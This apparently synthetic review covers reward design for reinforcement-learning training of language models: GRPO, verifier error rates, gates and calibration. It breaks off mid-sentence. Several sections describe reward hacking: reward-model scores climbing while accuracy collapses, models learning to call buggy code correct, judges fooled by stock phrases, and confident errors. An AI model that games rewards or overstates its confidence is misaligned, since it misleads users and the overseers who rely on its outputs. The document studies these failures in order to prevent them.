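# Designing rewards for language-model training that do not pay for confident errors

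## How a reward trains a language model, and how it comes to favour confident errors

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes a response by drawing one token after another. Developers first train it to predict text from a very large corpus, then usually on example conversations, and then in many cases by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. For models that write out their working before they answer, designers usually build the reward around a check of whether the final answer is right, and many add smaller rewards for things like layout or language. These details affect both how accurate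 the model becomes and what its wrong answers look like, including how confident they sound.

### From a score to a change in the model

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A *rollout* is one complete response sampled from the policy during training. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the training prompts and the responses the policy would give to them. This requires a way to score the sampled responses, but nobody has to write an ideal one.

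In mathematics and programming, software can score a model's answers. A *verifier* compares the final answer with a reference answer, or runs the code against tests, and returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Training on this score is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, contrast RLVR with the older practice of training a second model on people's preferences and using that model's output as the reward.

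The algorithm that recurs throughout this literature is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it samples several rollouts, the *group*, and scores them all. It then computes an *advantage* for each rollout:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, m is the group's mean reward and s is the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the rollout's probability up, and a negative one pushes it down. To limit how far a single update can go, the algorithm clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the text, and most versions also penalise drift from a reference copy of the model.

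Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6 and the group has four rollouts.

| Rollout ends with | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 112, "I am 95% sure" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 92, "perhaps 30% likely" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, dividing by four, is 0.433. The confident error, the hesitant error and the admission of ignorance all receive the same downward push, because the verifier scored each of them 0.

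The formula gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a phrase like "this is certainly right" becomes more or less likely along with whatever answer it accompanies. When all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, a 0/1 reward leaves every advantage at zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Some researchers change the formula. In *Honesty Is a Race*, for example, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

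### DeepSeek-R1 and the first shaping terms

The usual starting point is the reward that DeepSeek-AI (2025) described for its reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company first trained R1-Zero using only GRPO, with no example solutions, and sampled 16 rollouts for each question. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, assessed by checking the final answer or running the code, and to format, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem.

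R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, the company therefore introduced a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the chain of reasoning that were in the target language, and added it directly to the other rewards. An ablation (a comparison run without the term) showed that the term slightly reduced performance, but the company kept it because people preferred the more readable text. For reasoning tasks, the company avoided neural reward models, which are learned judges, because it had seen them lead to *reward hacking* in large-scale training, where the measured reward rises but the model doesn't do the task any better.

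The format and language rewards are both *shaping terms*, parts of the reward other than correctness. Both had sensible purposes; the format reward, for example, helps a verifier find the answer it has to check. But a plain sum adds them whether or not the answer is right. If accuracy and format are worth one point each, a wrong answer in the proper tags and wholly in English scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. That is four times the 0.5 scored by a wrong answer with no tags and half its words in another language, though it is no closer to the truth. A correct answer in the tags with 80% English words scores 2.8, so it still beats the best-formatted wrong answer, but by 0.8 instead of the full point assigned to accuracy.

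R1's results are good evidence that accuracy can rise even with terms like these. But we can't tell from accuracy figures what happened to the wrong answers, so we also have to measure confidence.

### Three meanings of confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that this field calls "confidence". *Stated* confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes next to its answer, such as "90%". *Consistency* is agreement across samples, measured for example by asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the most common answer appears. *Token probability* is the probability the model gave to the text it produced, which one can read from its internals without asking it anything.

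Token probability, consistency across samples and stated confidence can disagree badly. Token probability measures how likely the wording was, which, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, is different from the chance that the answer is correct. The gap is wider in reasoning models, because the working has usually settled the answer before the model writes it out, so the final tokens get a high probability however shaky the working was. Consistency can also mislead, since a model with a fixed misconception will repeat it in all twenty samples. Stated confidence is the easiest to collect and the easiest for a user to act on, but it tends to be coarse. Fan and colleagues found that the models they tested used only a handful of distinct values, and used the same ones for right and wrong answers. A *confident error* is therefore a wrong answer that either has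 a high stated confidence or appears in nearly all samples.

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of success. Of the answers to which a calibrated model attaches 0.9, about nine in ten are right. The standard summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

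ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Say a model answers 20 questions. It gives a confidence of 0.9 on ten of them and gets six right, a gap of 0.3 between confidence and accuracy. It gives a confidence of 0.5 on the other ten and gets five right, a gap of zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15.

ECE has two weaknesses that matter for the evidence below. It can improve without any change in how the model states its confidence. For example, a model that always claims 0.95 has an ECE of 0.55 when it gets 40% of answers right and 0.35 when it gets 60% right. A model can also get a perfect ECE of zero by being right 60% of the time and attaching 0.6 to every answer, though its confidence then doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more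 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than chance.

### Why a 0/1 reward favours guessing

If a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer to a question correctly, a guess receives an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 under a 0/1 reward. *Abstention*, which means declining to answer, receives 0. Guessing therefore has the higher average reward, and still would if the chance of being right were 1%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) objects that this reward scores a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer, and an abstention the same as a mistake.

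The same argument applies to each group in GRPO. If a group has 16 rollouts on that question, eight guesses and eight abstentions, then about 43% of the time all the guesses are wrong, every reward is 0 and nothing changes. If exactly one guess is correct, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen rollouts get −0.26 each. The advantages sum to about +2.07 for the eight guesses and −2.07 for the eight abstentions. Each wrong guess becomes less likely, but no outcome favours abstaining over guessing, so abstentions gradually disappear over many groups.

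This explains lost abstentions. It does not by itself explain rising confidence, because a 0/1 reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. Fan and colleagues say only that nothing in the objective pushes a confident error down. Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that, unless the objective also rewards variety, any policy with the highest possible accuracy puts all its probability on one correct response. Their proof supports a weaker claim. The reward permits this collapse but doesn't require it, because a policy that spreads its probability over several correct responses also earns the full reward. Whether confidence actually rises has to be measured.

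### What happens to abstention and confidence in practice

Measurements mostly agree that training with a correctness reward makes models abstain less. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on competition mathematics with such a reward, then tested them on three sets of questions that have no answer, for instance because a needed quantity is missing. Refusals fell in all four models, by more than 80% in the worst cases. After training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8% of the unanswerable word problems in one set, and the other three models declined 1% or less.

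*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found abstention 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from. This is limited evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models were trained on worked reasoning examples and had no reinforcement learning of their own. The paper's tests of Tülu 3, a family of open models, are more direct evidence. Its developers published a checkpoint after each training stage, so the effect of the RLVR stage can be measured separately, and abstention dropped in that stage too. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and also attributes worse abstention to the reasoning training.

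The effect on calibration was mixed. Damani and colleagues used a 0/1 reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the needed paragraphs. On that task, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly moved (53.3% to 53.9%) and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

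The two results can be reconciled by comparing average stated confidence, which equals accuracy plus ECE if a model is overconfident at every confidence level. For the trained model, the sum is 1.00 on both the training task and the other tasks, as expected if its stated confidence is near 100% for almost every answer. For the untrained model, it is about 0.93 on both. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because the answers became more accurate, which narrowed the gap between accuracy and stated confidence. The trained model's AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence carried no information about which answers were right.

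Ma and colleagues report that GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98. This seems to be confidence measured from token probabilities, not stated confidence, because the accompanying error figures match their token-probability results. For stated confidence, they report that average ECE over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 0.435 to 0.372, while average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%. Adding ECE to accuracy, as before, suggests that stated confidence rose modestly, from roughly 0.90 to 0.95.

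*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 on factual questions. The number of questions left unattempted fell from 480 to 81, consistent with the results above. But on the questions that both models attempted, ECE fell from 0.496 to 0.317 while accuracy rose by only seven points, so stated confidence probably fell instead of rising. R1's training included several rounds of learning from examples as well as reinforcement learning, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Correctness-only training seems to reduce abstention reliably. It also commonly inflates stated confidence, but that effect may depend a good deal on the rest of the training recipe.

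### Two separate faults

A reward can go wrong here in two ways that call for different repairs. The first is to reward a wrong answer for its other qualities. The summed reward in DeepSeek-R1 does this when it gives credit for tags and consistent language on a failed problem, and dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly amplify even a small credit. Bottman and Oblomkov study a purer case, in which a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. No test can confirm "correct", so that answer earns a fixed reward b unchecked, even when the function is broken. An attempt to find the bug succeeds with probability p and earns r if it does. To a first approximation, training favours calling a broken function correct whenever b is greater than p × r. One of their models found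 a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts before training, so with r = 1, any unchecked reward above 0.735 would teach it to call broken code correct.

The other fault is failing to penalize a wrong answer for its confidence. A bare 0/1 reward avoids the first fault, since it never rewards a wrong answer, but it has the second. If "112, I am 95% sure" and "92, perhaps 30% likely" are both wrong, both earn zero. Fixing one fault does not fix the other. If a designer applies the format and language terms only to correct answers, every error again earns zero, however confident it is. If the designer keeps the plain sum and adds a proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one, training encourages the model to express doubt, but a wrong answer in neat tags still earns the reward for the tags.

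## Choosing the correctness check

A designer has to know which answers are wrong before withholding bonuses from them or penalizing their confidence. RLVR relies on a verifier for this, and verifiers make mistakes. Answer matchers reject correct answers in unusual notation, test suites miss bugs, and judge models accept wrong answers that open with certain phrases. The harm depends on how many mistakes the verifier makes and whether they follow a pattern that the model can learn during training.

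### How verifier errors enter the reward

Let FP, the false-positive rate, be the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and let FN, the false-negative rate, be the share of correct answers that it rejects. Suppose a response has a true chance p of being correct. With probability p(1 − FN) it is correct and the verifier accepts it. With probability (1 − p)FP it is wrong and the verifier accepts it anyway. Either way it earns 1, so

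average measured reward = p(1 − FN) + (1 − p)FP = FP + (1 − FP − FN)p

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same formula. A model that is always wrong receives a reward of FP, and the measured reward rises by 1 − FP − FN as true accuracy goes from 0 to 1.

If a model gets 20% of 1,000 rollouts right, a verifier with a false-positive rate (FP) of 0.1 and a false-negative rate (FN) of 0.2 accepts 160 of the 200 correct answers and 80 of the 800 wrong ones. The average measured reward is 0.24, and a third of the accepted answers are wrong.

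Suppose the designer adds a bonus for clear layout and gives it only when the verifier accepts the answer. This correctness gate withholds the bonus from 720 wrong answers, but the other 80 still receive it and 40 correct answers lose it. The share of bonuses that goes to wrong answers grows as questions get harder. If the model is right only 2% of the time, the verifier accepts 16 correct answers and 98 wrong ones, so 86% of the bonuses go to wrong answers.

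### Errors that strike at random

If the verifier's false-positive rate (FP) is the same for every kind of wrong answer, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the same for every kind of correct answer, training still moves in the right direction. Rad, Filom and colleagues show in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that under GRPO the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where J = 1 − FP − FN and σ is the standard deviation of the measured reward. In the 20% case above, the difference is 1/0.4 = 2.5 with a perfect verifier and 0.7/0.427 = 1.64 with the noisy one, so the push towards correct answers is about a third weaker.

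In their model, wrong answers eventually die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificial noise in the reward. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was above 0 and fell when it was below. Late in training, false negatives do more harm than false positives. Without false negatives, the remaining share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with them it falls only as 1/t.

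Real training runs stop long before the limit, and noisy rewards can harm the model during training. Cai and colleagues report that noisy rewards cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 60.7 to 50.0, while clean rewards left it at 61.1.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on the natural errors of weak unit-test suites, with preregistered predictions. As the theory predicts for positive J, the share of false positives did not grow in any of the three settings, though in two of them it didn't shrink either. Close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that one could have identified beforehand.

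False positives affect hard prompts most. If a model never solves a prompt and the check's false-positive rate is 0.1, about 81% of groups of 16 rollouts contain at least one false positive, and every rollout that gets a positive advantage is wrong. When the false positives are random, the resulting updates roughly cancel over many groups.

### Errors that depend on style

They don't cancel when the verifier favours a particular style. Imagine a judge model that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers whatever their tone, but accepts 5% of wrong answers that hedge and 40% of wrong answers that sound certain. If both tones are right 20% of the time, the average rewards are

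- hedged: 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.22
- certain: 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.50

Training therefore favours the certain tone, although answers in that tone are no more accurate. Hedged answers would have to be right 53% of the time to earn as much. J is positive for both tones (0.85 and 0.50), so a positive J does not prevent this bias. Rad and colleagues' guarantee assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass the check.

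Real judge models have this weakness. Cai and colleagues cite work in which judges, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. Using the group's majority answer as the label has a similar flaw, because it accepts a wrong answer if the model gives that answer most often.

Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on format. Their artificial verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers regardless of format, but rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. J was positive in every format, yet Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6% after training.

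### Comparing the available checks

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran several checks on 750 model answers to 250 mathematics problems. They chose problems whose answers are hard to verify, so the rejection rates are higher than a designer would see on ordinary problems. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (FP) | J |
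|---|---|---|---|
| Strict answer matcher | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Matcher that recognizes equivalent forms | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, low pass mark | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, high pass mark | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

A reward model is a learned scorer that can serve as a correctness check once the designer sets a pass mark. With the low pass mark, its J is almost the same as the trained verifier's, so the theory predicts similar progress, but it accepts seven times as many wrong answers. On questions that the language model gets right 20% of the time, 67% of the answers the reward model accepts would be wrong, compared with 34% for the trained verifier. A designer worried about confident errors should therefore look at FP separately from J.

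**Exact matching** errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. Cai and colleagues give the example of an answer of 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3, and cite a dataset in which more than 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. Better parsing fixes much of this at little risk, as the second row of the table suggests.

**Unit tests** accept any program whose bugs they don't trigger, and they reject correct programs when the tests are wrong. In *COBALT*, a method for training models to revise code over several attempts, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found reinforcement learning very sensitive to noise in a set of competition problems. They ran up to 16 known solutions for each problem and dropped the problem if none passed every test. This catches tests that reject correct programs, but not tests that are too weak.

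Training on test results can also make a model defer to bad tests. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two tests and showed the results to the model as feedback. Qwen3-8B changed its program to satisfy a wrong test in 229 cases before training and 855 after. Adding wrong tests to the training data cut the number to 85.

**Judge models** can recognize answers that no rule can parse, but training on their verdicts has had mixed results. Cai and colleagues found that a judge's rewards produced lower average accuracy than a rule-based checker's for all four models they trained. With the judge, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after. Tao and colleagues had better results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge. Models trained with it did about as well as those trained with a rule-based checker on easily checked benchmarks (58.1% against 58.3%) and better on hard-to-check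 ones (62.5% against 57.1%). However, GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check answers, so that comparison itself partly relied on a judge model.

A raw reward-model score is even riskier. When Tao and colleagues trained on this score alone, with problems that rules could not verify, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps, but accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero by step 150.

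### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer can estimate FP and FN, the formula for the measured reward can be run backwards. Cai and colleagues' *backward correction* replaces each measured reward R with

(R − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With a false-positive rate (FP) of 0.1 and a false-negative rate (FN) of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. The reward then averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The correction requires both error rates, and it magnifies noise when its denominator, 1 − FP − FN, is small.

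Their *forward correction* requires only FN. It replaces advantages with weights of FN for accepted answers and FN − 1 for rejected ones, here +0.2 and −0.8. To estimate FN during training, they had a small judge model recheck a random 10% of the answers the rule rejected and counted how many rejections it overturned.

GRPO's usual normalization would cancel both corrections, because each one only shifts and rescales a 0/1 reward. Cai and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, and for the forward correction they also stopped subtracting the mean.

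With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected rule in all four models. Accepting answers that the rule rejected but the judge approved, without the correction, did worse than the uncorrected rule in three of the four, perhaps because the judge accepted some wrong answers. In the format-dependent test, accuracy rose from 17.6% to 31.2% with the backward correction and to 31.9% with the forward correction.

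It is less clear why the corrections work. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a constant shift in the reward doesn't change the expected direction of learning. With uniform errors, then, the uncorrected reward already gives the right expected direction. Part of the gain may come from dropping the normalization. For instance, when every rollout in a group is wrong, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, while the forward correction makes them all less likely. The uncorrected runs kept the normalization, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

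Neither correction identifies which accepted answers are wrong, so a false positive still gets a positive weight and would still receive any bonus that depends on passing the check.

### Using a rule to contain a learned score

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, combines a rule with few false positives and a reward model that can tell one rejected answer from another. The rule first splits a group into accepted and rejected answers. Within each part, HERO rescales the reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. Calling the rescaled score s, the reward is

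- rejected answers: −α + 2αs
- accepted answers: (1 − β) + 2βs

With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore can't receive a higher reward than an accepted one, whatever score the reward model gives it.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 easily verified problems using HERO, which combines a rule with a reward model. The trained model averaged 62.0% on four easily checked benchmarks, compared with 58.3% when trained with the rule alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. A plain weighted sum of the two signals reached at most 58.7%, so the gain came from how HERO combined them.

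Most of HERO's gain came from ranking the rejected answers. Accuracy was 61.4% when only rejected answers received learned scores, compared with 60.3% when only accepted answers did. Ranking rejected answers helps when some of them are nearly correct, or are correct but oddly written. In a group where every answer is wrong, though, the reward model's scores alone determine which error becomes more likely, and group normalization can turn small differences in score into large advantages. Tao and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so HERO's effect on how confident the remaining errors sound is unknown.

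### Partial credit

The same trade-off arises when a designer gives credit for partial success. In Rad and colleagues' equations for a 0/1 check, a success rate of zero stays at zero. A very low success rate is little better, because if a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, more than 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. If a program is instead rewarded for the share of tests it passes, the model can learn from these groups, because some failures score higher than others.

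Chen and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs and found that models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. They give no figures, but they changed the main part of the reward to four levels:

| Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| At least half, but not all | 0.2 |
| Some, but fewer than half | 0 |
| None | −0.1 |

The four levels help by making a full solution worth attempting at a lower probability of success. Suppose a model can either write a safe program that always passes 80% of the tests or attempt a full solution that passes all of them with probability q and only 20% otherwise. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the safe program gets 0.8 and the attempt gets q + 0.2(1 − q) on average, so the attempt is better only when q is above 0.75. With the four levels, the safe program gets 0.2 and the attempt averages q, so the attempt is better when q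 is above 0.2. With a 0/1 reward, the attempt is better whenever q is above 0.

Partial credit therefore helps a model that almost never succeeds, provided that passing more tests is a step towards a full solution. It trains the model to aim for partial results when these are easy to reach and get a higher reward than a genuine attempt at the full problem. For example, a program that always prints "no" may pass half the tests for a yes/no problem, and even the four-level reward would give it 0.2.

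Choosing suitable problems can reduce the need for partial credit. Chen and colleagues trained only on attempts from sequences that contained at least one fully correct program, and dropped problems that the model always solved on the first try. Short factual answers often can't be partly correct in any meaningful way. If a question asks for a year and the right answer is 1913, 1912 is no better than 1850 unless the user would accept a near miss.

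## Combining correctness with other terms: sums, gates and products

A designer who wants more than correctness, such as sound reasoning or a readable layout, has to fold everything into one number, because GRPO compares rollouts by a single reward each. The rule for combining the terms decides whether a wrong answer can earn anything. Let c be 1 if the answer passes the correctness check and 0 if it fails, let b be a shaping score between 0 and 1, and let w be the weight on b. The common rules are:

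- weighted sum: c + wb
- hard gate: c + wcb, which gives a wrong answer nothing for b (with a 0/1 check this is the product c(1 + wb))
- soft gate: c + wgb, where g is 1 for a right answer and a smaller positive number for a wrong one
- smooth gate: s + w × g(s) × b, where s is a graded correctness score from 0 to 1 and g(s) rises continuously from zero
- format first: nothing unless the response has the required layout, and then any of the rules above

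The table gives rewards for w = 0.5, with a soft gate that lets wrong answers keep a fifth of the bonus.

| Response | Sum | Soft gate | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well presented | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right, plain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, well presented | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain attempt, right 30% of the time (average) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All three rules score right answers above wrong ones. But a model can't choose to be right, and training compares ways of responding by their average reward. Under the sum, a well-presented wrong answer earns more on average than a plain attempt whenever the attempt has less than a 50% chance of success. The threshold is 10% under the soft gate and zero under the hard gate.

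A well-presented attempt would do better still under the sum, with an average of 0.8, so the sum does harm only when presentation and correctness compete, either because the effort of earning the bonus makes the answer worse or because the model learns the bonus much faster than the task. Suppose good presentation lowers the chance of success from 30% to some smaller number q. Under the sum, good presentation scores higher even if q is zero. Under the hard gate, it scores higher only if 1.5q is more than 0.3, which means q must be above 20%. The weight w still matters under a hard gate, because the model can lose up to w/(1 + w) of its right answers, which is a third here.

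### A search agent trained on a sum

The fullest account of a sum going wrong is in a practitioner's book of failed and repaired training runs. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The reward had five parts:

F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions

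The F1 score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Grounding measures how far the retrieved passages support the answer. The penalties apply to the number of searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed search commands.

At step 500, the model's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but held-out accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the run broke down, with responses growing too long and being truncated. Verma doubled the length limit, but the run broke down again at step 1,416.

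Verma's explanation is that each term was rewarded independently, so the model could earn the behavioural points without being right. This fits well with the model's behaviour at step 1,000, when it was making only about one search per question. That keeps the cost and redundancy penalties low but isn't enough for questions that need two separate facts.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it may seem. Accuracy fell by 6.9 points, but two evaluations of a single later checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a larger gap that Verma reports but does not resolve. The second breakdown rules out the length limit as the cause, but it doesn't show that the sum was responsible. In a later ablation without the gate, the model completed training, though it did worse than with the gate. The other runs in that series used Clip-Cov, a technique that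 limits how quickly a model's outputs become uniform, which may have prevented the breakdown. The sum probably explains the drift away from correct answers better than it explains the final collapse.

### Verma's gate, and what smoothness is for

The replacement reward was

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

with the same kind of weights inside the brackets. Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The multiplier on the other terms takes these values:

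| F1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0.052 | 0.172 | 0.311 | 0.468 | 0.731 |

The sigmoid has little effect on the gate because it rises only from 0.5 to 0.731 over this range. Multiplying by F1 alone would give a similar gate once the weights were adjusted.

Since F1 counts shared words, some plainly wrong answers get a high gate value. If the reference is "George Washington Carver" and the model names a different person, "George Washington", F1 is 0.8 and the gate is 0.55. That is three quarters of the gate's value for the right answer, so the model still receives most of the credit for grounding.

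Verma tested the design by removing parts of it. With F1 as the only reward, the model made more and more pointless searches and the run collapsed by about step 600. Without the gate, the run did not collapse but did worse. Without Clip-Cov, accuracy swung up and down. Verma reports that a gate with a constant value did worst of the changes to the reward's structure. A constant gate is equivalent to a sum with rescaled weights, so it is unclear why it should do worse than the plain sum. The book describes these outcomes without giving scores. The tests of individual terms are less complete. The run without grounding ran out of memory near step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty at about step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty had not started. The ablations support having some terms besides F1, but their support for the gate is weaker.

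Verma recommends a smooth gate over a hard one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO don't need that. They estimate the gradient of the expected reward as

average of R × ∇ log π(response)

where π(response) is the probability the model gives to the response. The derivative is of the model's log-probability. The reward R enters only as a number, and it can jump from 0 to 1 as freely as it likes, which is why a plain pass/fail verifier works at all.

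A smooth gate can only help by giving graded credit. Suppose two rollouts both have an F1 of 0.5, and only one bases its answer on the retrieved text. A gate that opens only for an exact match scores them equally. Verma's gate gives the grounded one an extra 0.311 times the weight on grounding, so the model can learn to use its sources before it gets whole answers right. A hard threshold also makes rewards jump more between similar rollouts, which can make updates noisier. Both arguments for grading are reasonable, but Verma reports no run that compares a smooth gate with a hard one. Graded credit also brings back the problem with partial credit for code, where the model can end up giving answers that are only partly right.

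### Penalties behind a gate

Verma's gate multiplies the penalties as well as the grounding bonus, so wasted searches lower the reward only for right answers. Take two answers with an F1 of zero, one after a single search and one after ten searches that incur a penalty of 0.3. They score 0 and −0.3 under the sum, but both score 0 under the gated reward. A right answer with the same ten searches drops from 1 to 0.78. If the penalties were large enough to bring the bracket below about −1.37, a fully right answer would score below zero, and therefore below a wrong one.

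A penalty for misplaced confidence has no effect behind a correctness gate, because the gate removes the penalty from wrong answers, which are the only ones it was meant for. A gated bonus for confidence is worse. If a right answer scores 1 + wq, where q is the stated confidence, and a wrong one scores 0, then a model with a chance p of being right gets an average reward of p(1 + wq). That is highest at q = 1 whatever p is, so training favours claiming certainty even though no wrong answer receives the bonus.

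Gating only the bonuses on correctness may not be enough, because an ungated penalty for a behavior can act as an ungated bonus for avoiding it. Under GRPO, subtracting 0.1 from a rollout's reward for missing tags has the same effect as adding 0.1 for correct tags, since the two rewards differ by a constant and the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Similarly, an ungated penalty on searches rewards a model for not searching, so the model can increase its reward by giving up early.

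A more useful question is whether the model can avoid the penalty by abandoning the task. In a later chapter on web agents, Verma sorts terms roughly this way. Penalties for malformed commands, unsafe actions and repeated identical actions always apply. Credit for progress requires a check that the page's state has changed, for instance that a form now holds the correct values, and clicking on the form isn't enough. Rewards for efficiency and a short path count only after success or verified progress, so that the model doesn't earn them by stopping too soon.

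### Gates on reasoning quality

Many designers want to reward good reasoning as well as a right answer, which requires a learned scorer or judge model to rate the reasoning. Because these scorers are easy to fool, rewarding reasoning is the hardest test of a rule for combining reward terms.

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained models on mathematics problems with three linked parts, the last of which usually asks for a proof. A judge model, o3-mini, decides whether the final part is correct and also gives the reasoning a process score p from 1 to 5. The reward is

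- correct: 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)
- wrong: 0

A correct answer thus earns between 0.7 and 1. The gate is there because the question states the claim to be proved, so a model can write invalid steps, copy the claim as its conclusion and produce something that looks like a proof. With the same weights in a plain sum, a failed proof with a process score of 3 would earn 0.3.

Tu and colleagues compared three versions of the reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

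| Reward | Accuracy | Problems solved, of 46 | Wrong answers with a process score of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 | 0.0% |

Training used 105 of the dataset's 151 problems, leaving 46 for testing, so the hard gate's lead is only two or three problems, which is within the normal variation between runs. The 45.65% is an average of three runs that solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Under some other training conditions in the paper, runs that differed only in their random seed were five problems apart.

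The last column covers wrong answers with a process score of 3, the highest the judge's instructions allowed for a wrong answer. The rate of exactly zero under the hard gate may be less decisive than it looks. The gate changes the reward but not the judge's score, so the judge can still give a wrong answer a 3. The zero may therefore mean that the figure counts rewards after gating, in which case it is zero by definition. The experiment was also a harsh test of the sum, because each group had only two rollouts, and group normalization then turns any difference in reward, however small, into the same pair of advantages.

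Programming offers a stricter correctness check. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained a reward model to tell better reasoning from worse, using pairs in which a language model had deliberately improved or damaged an explanation. For each program the total reward is

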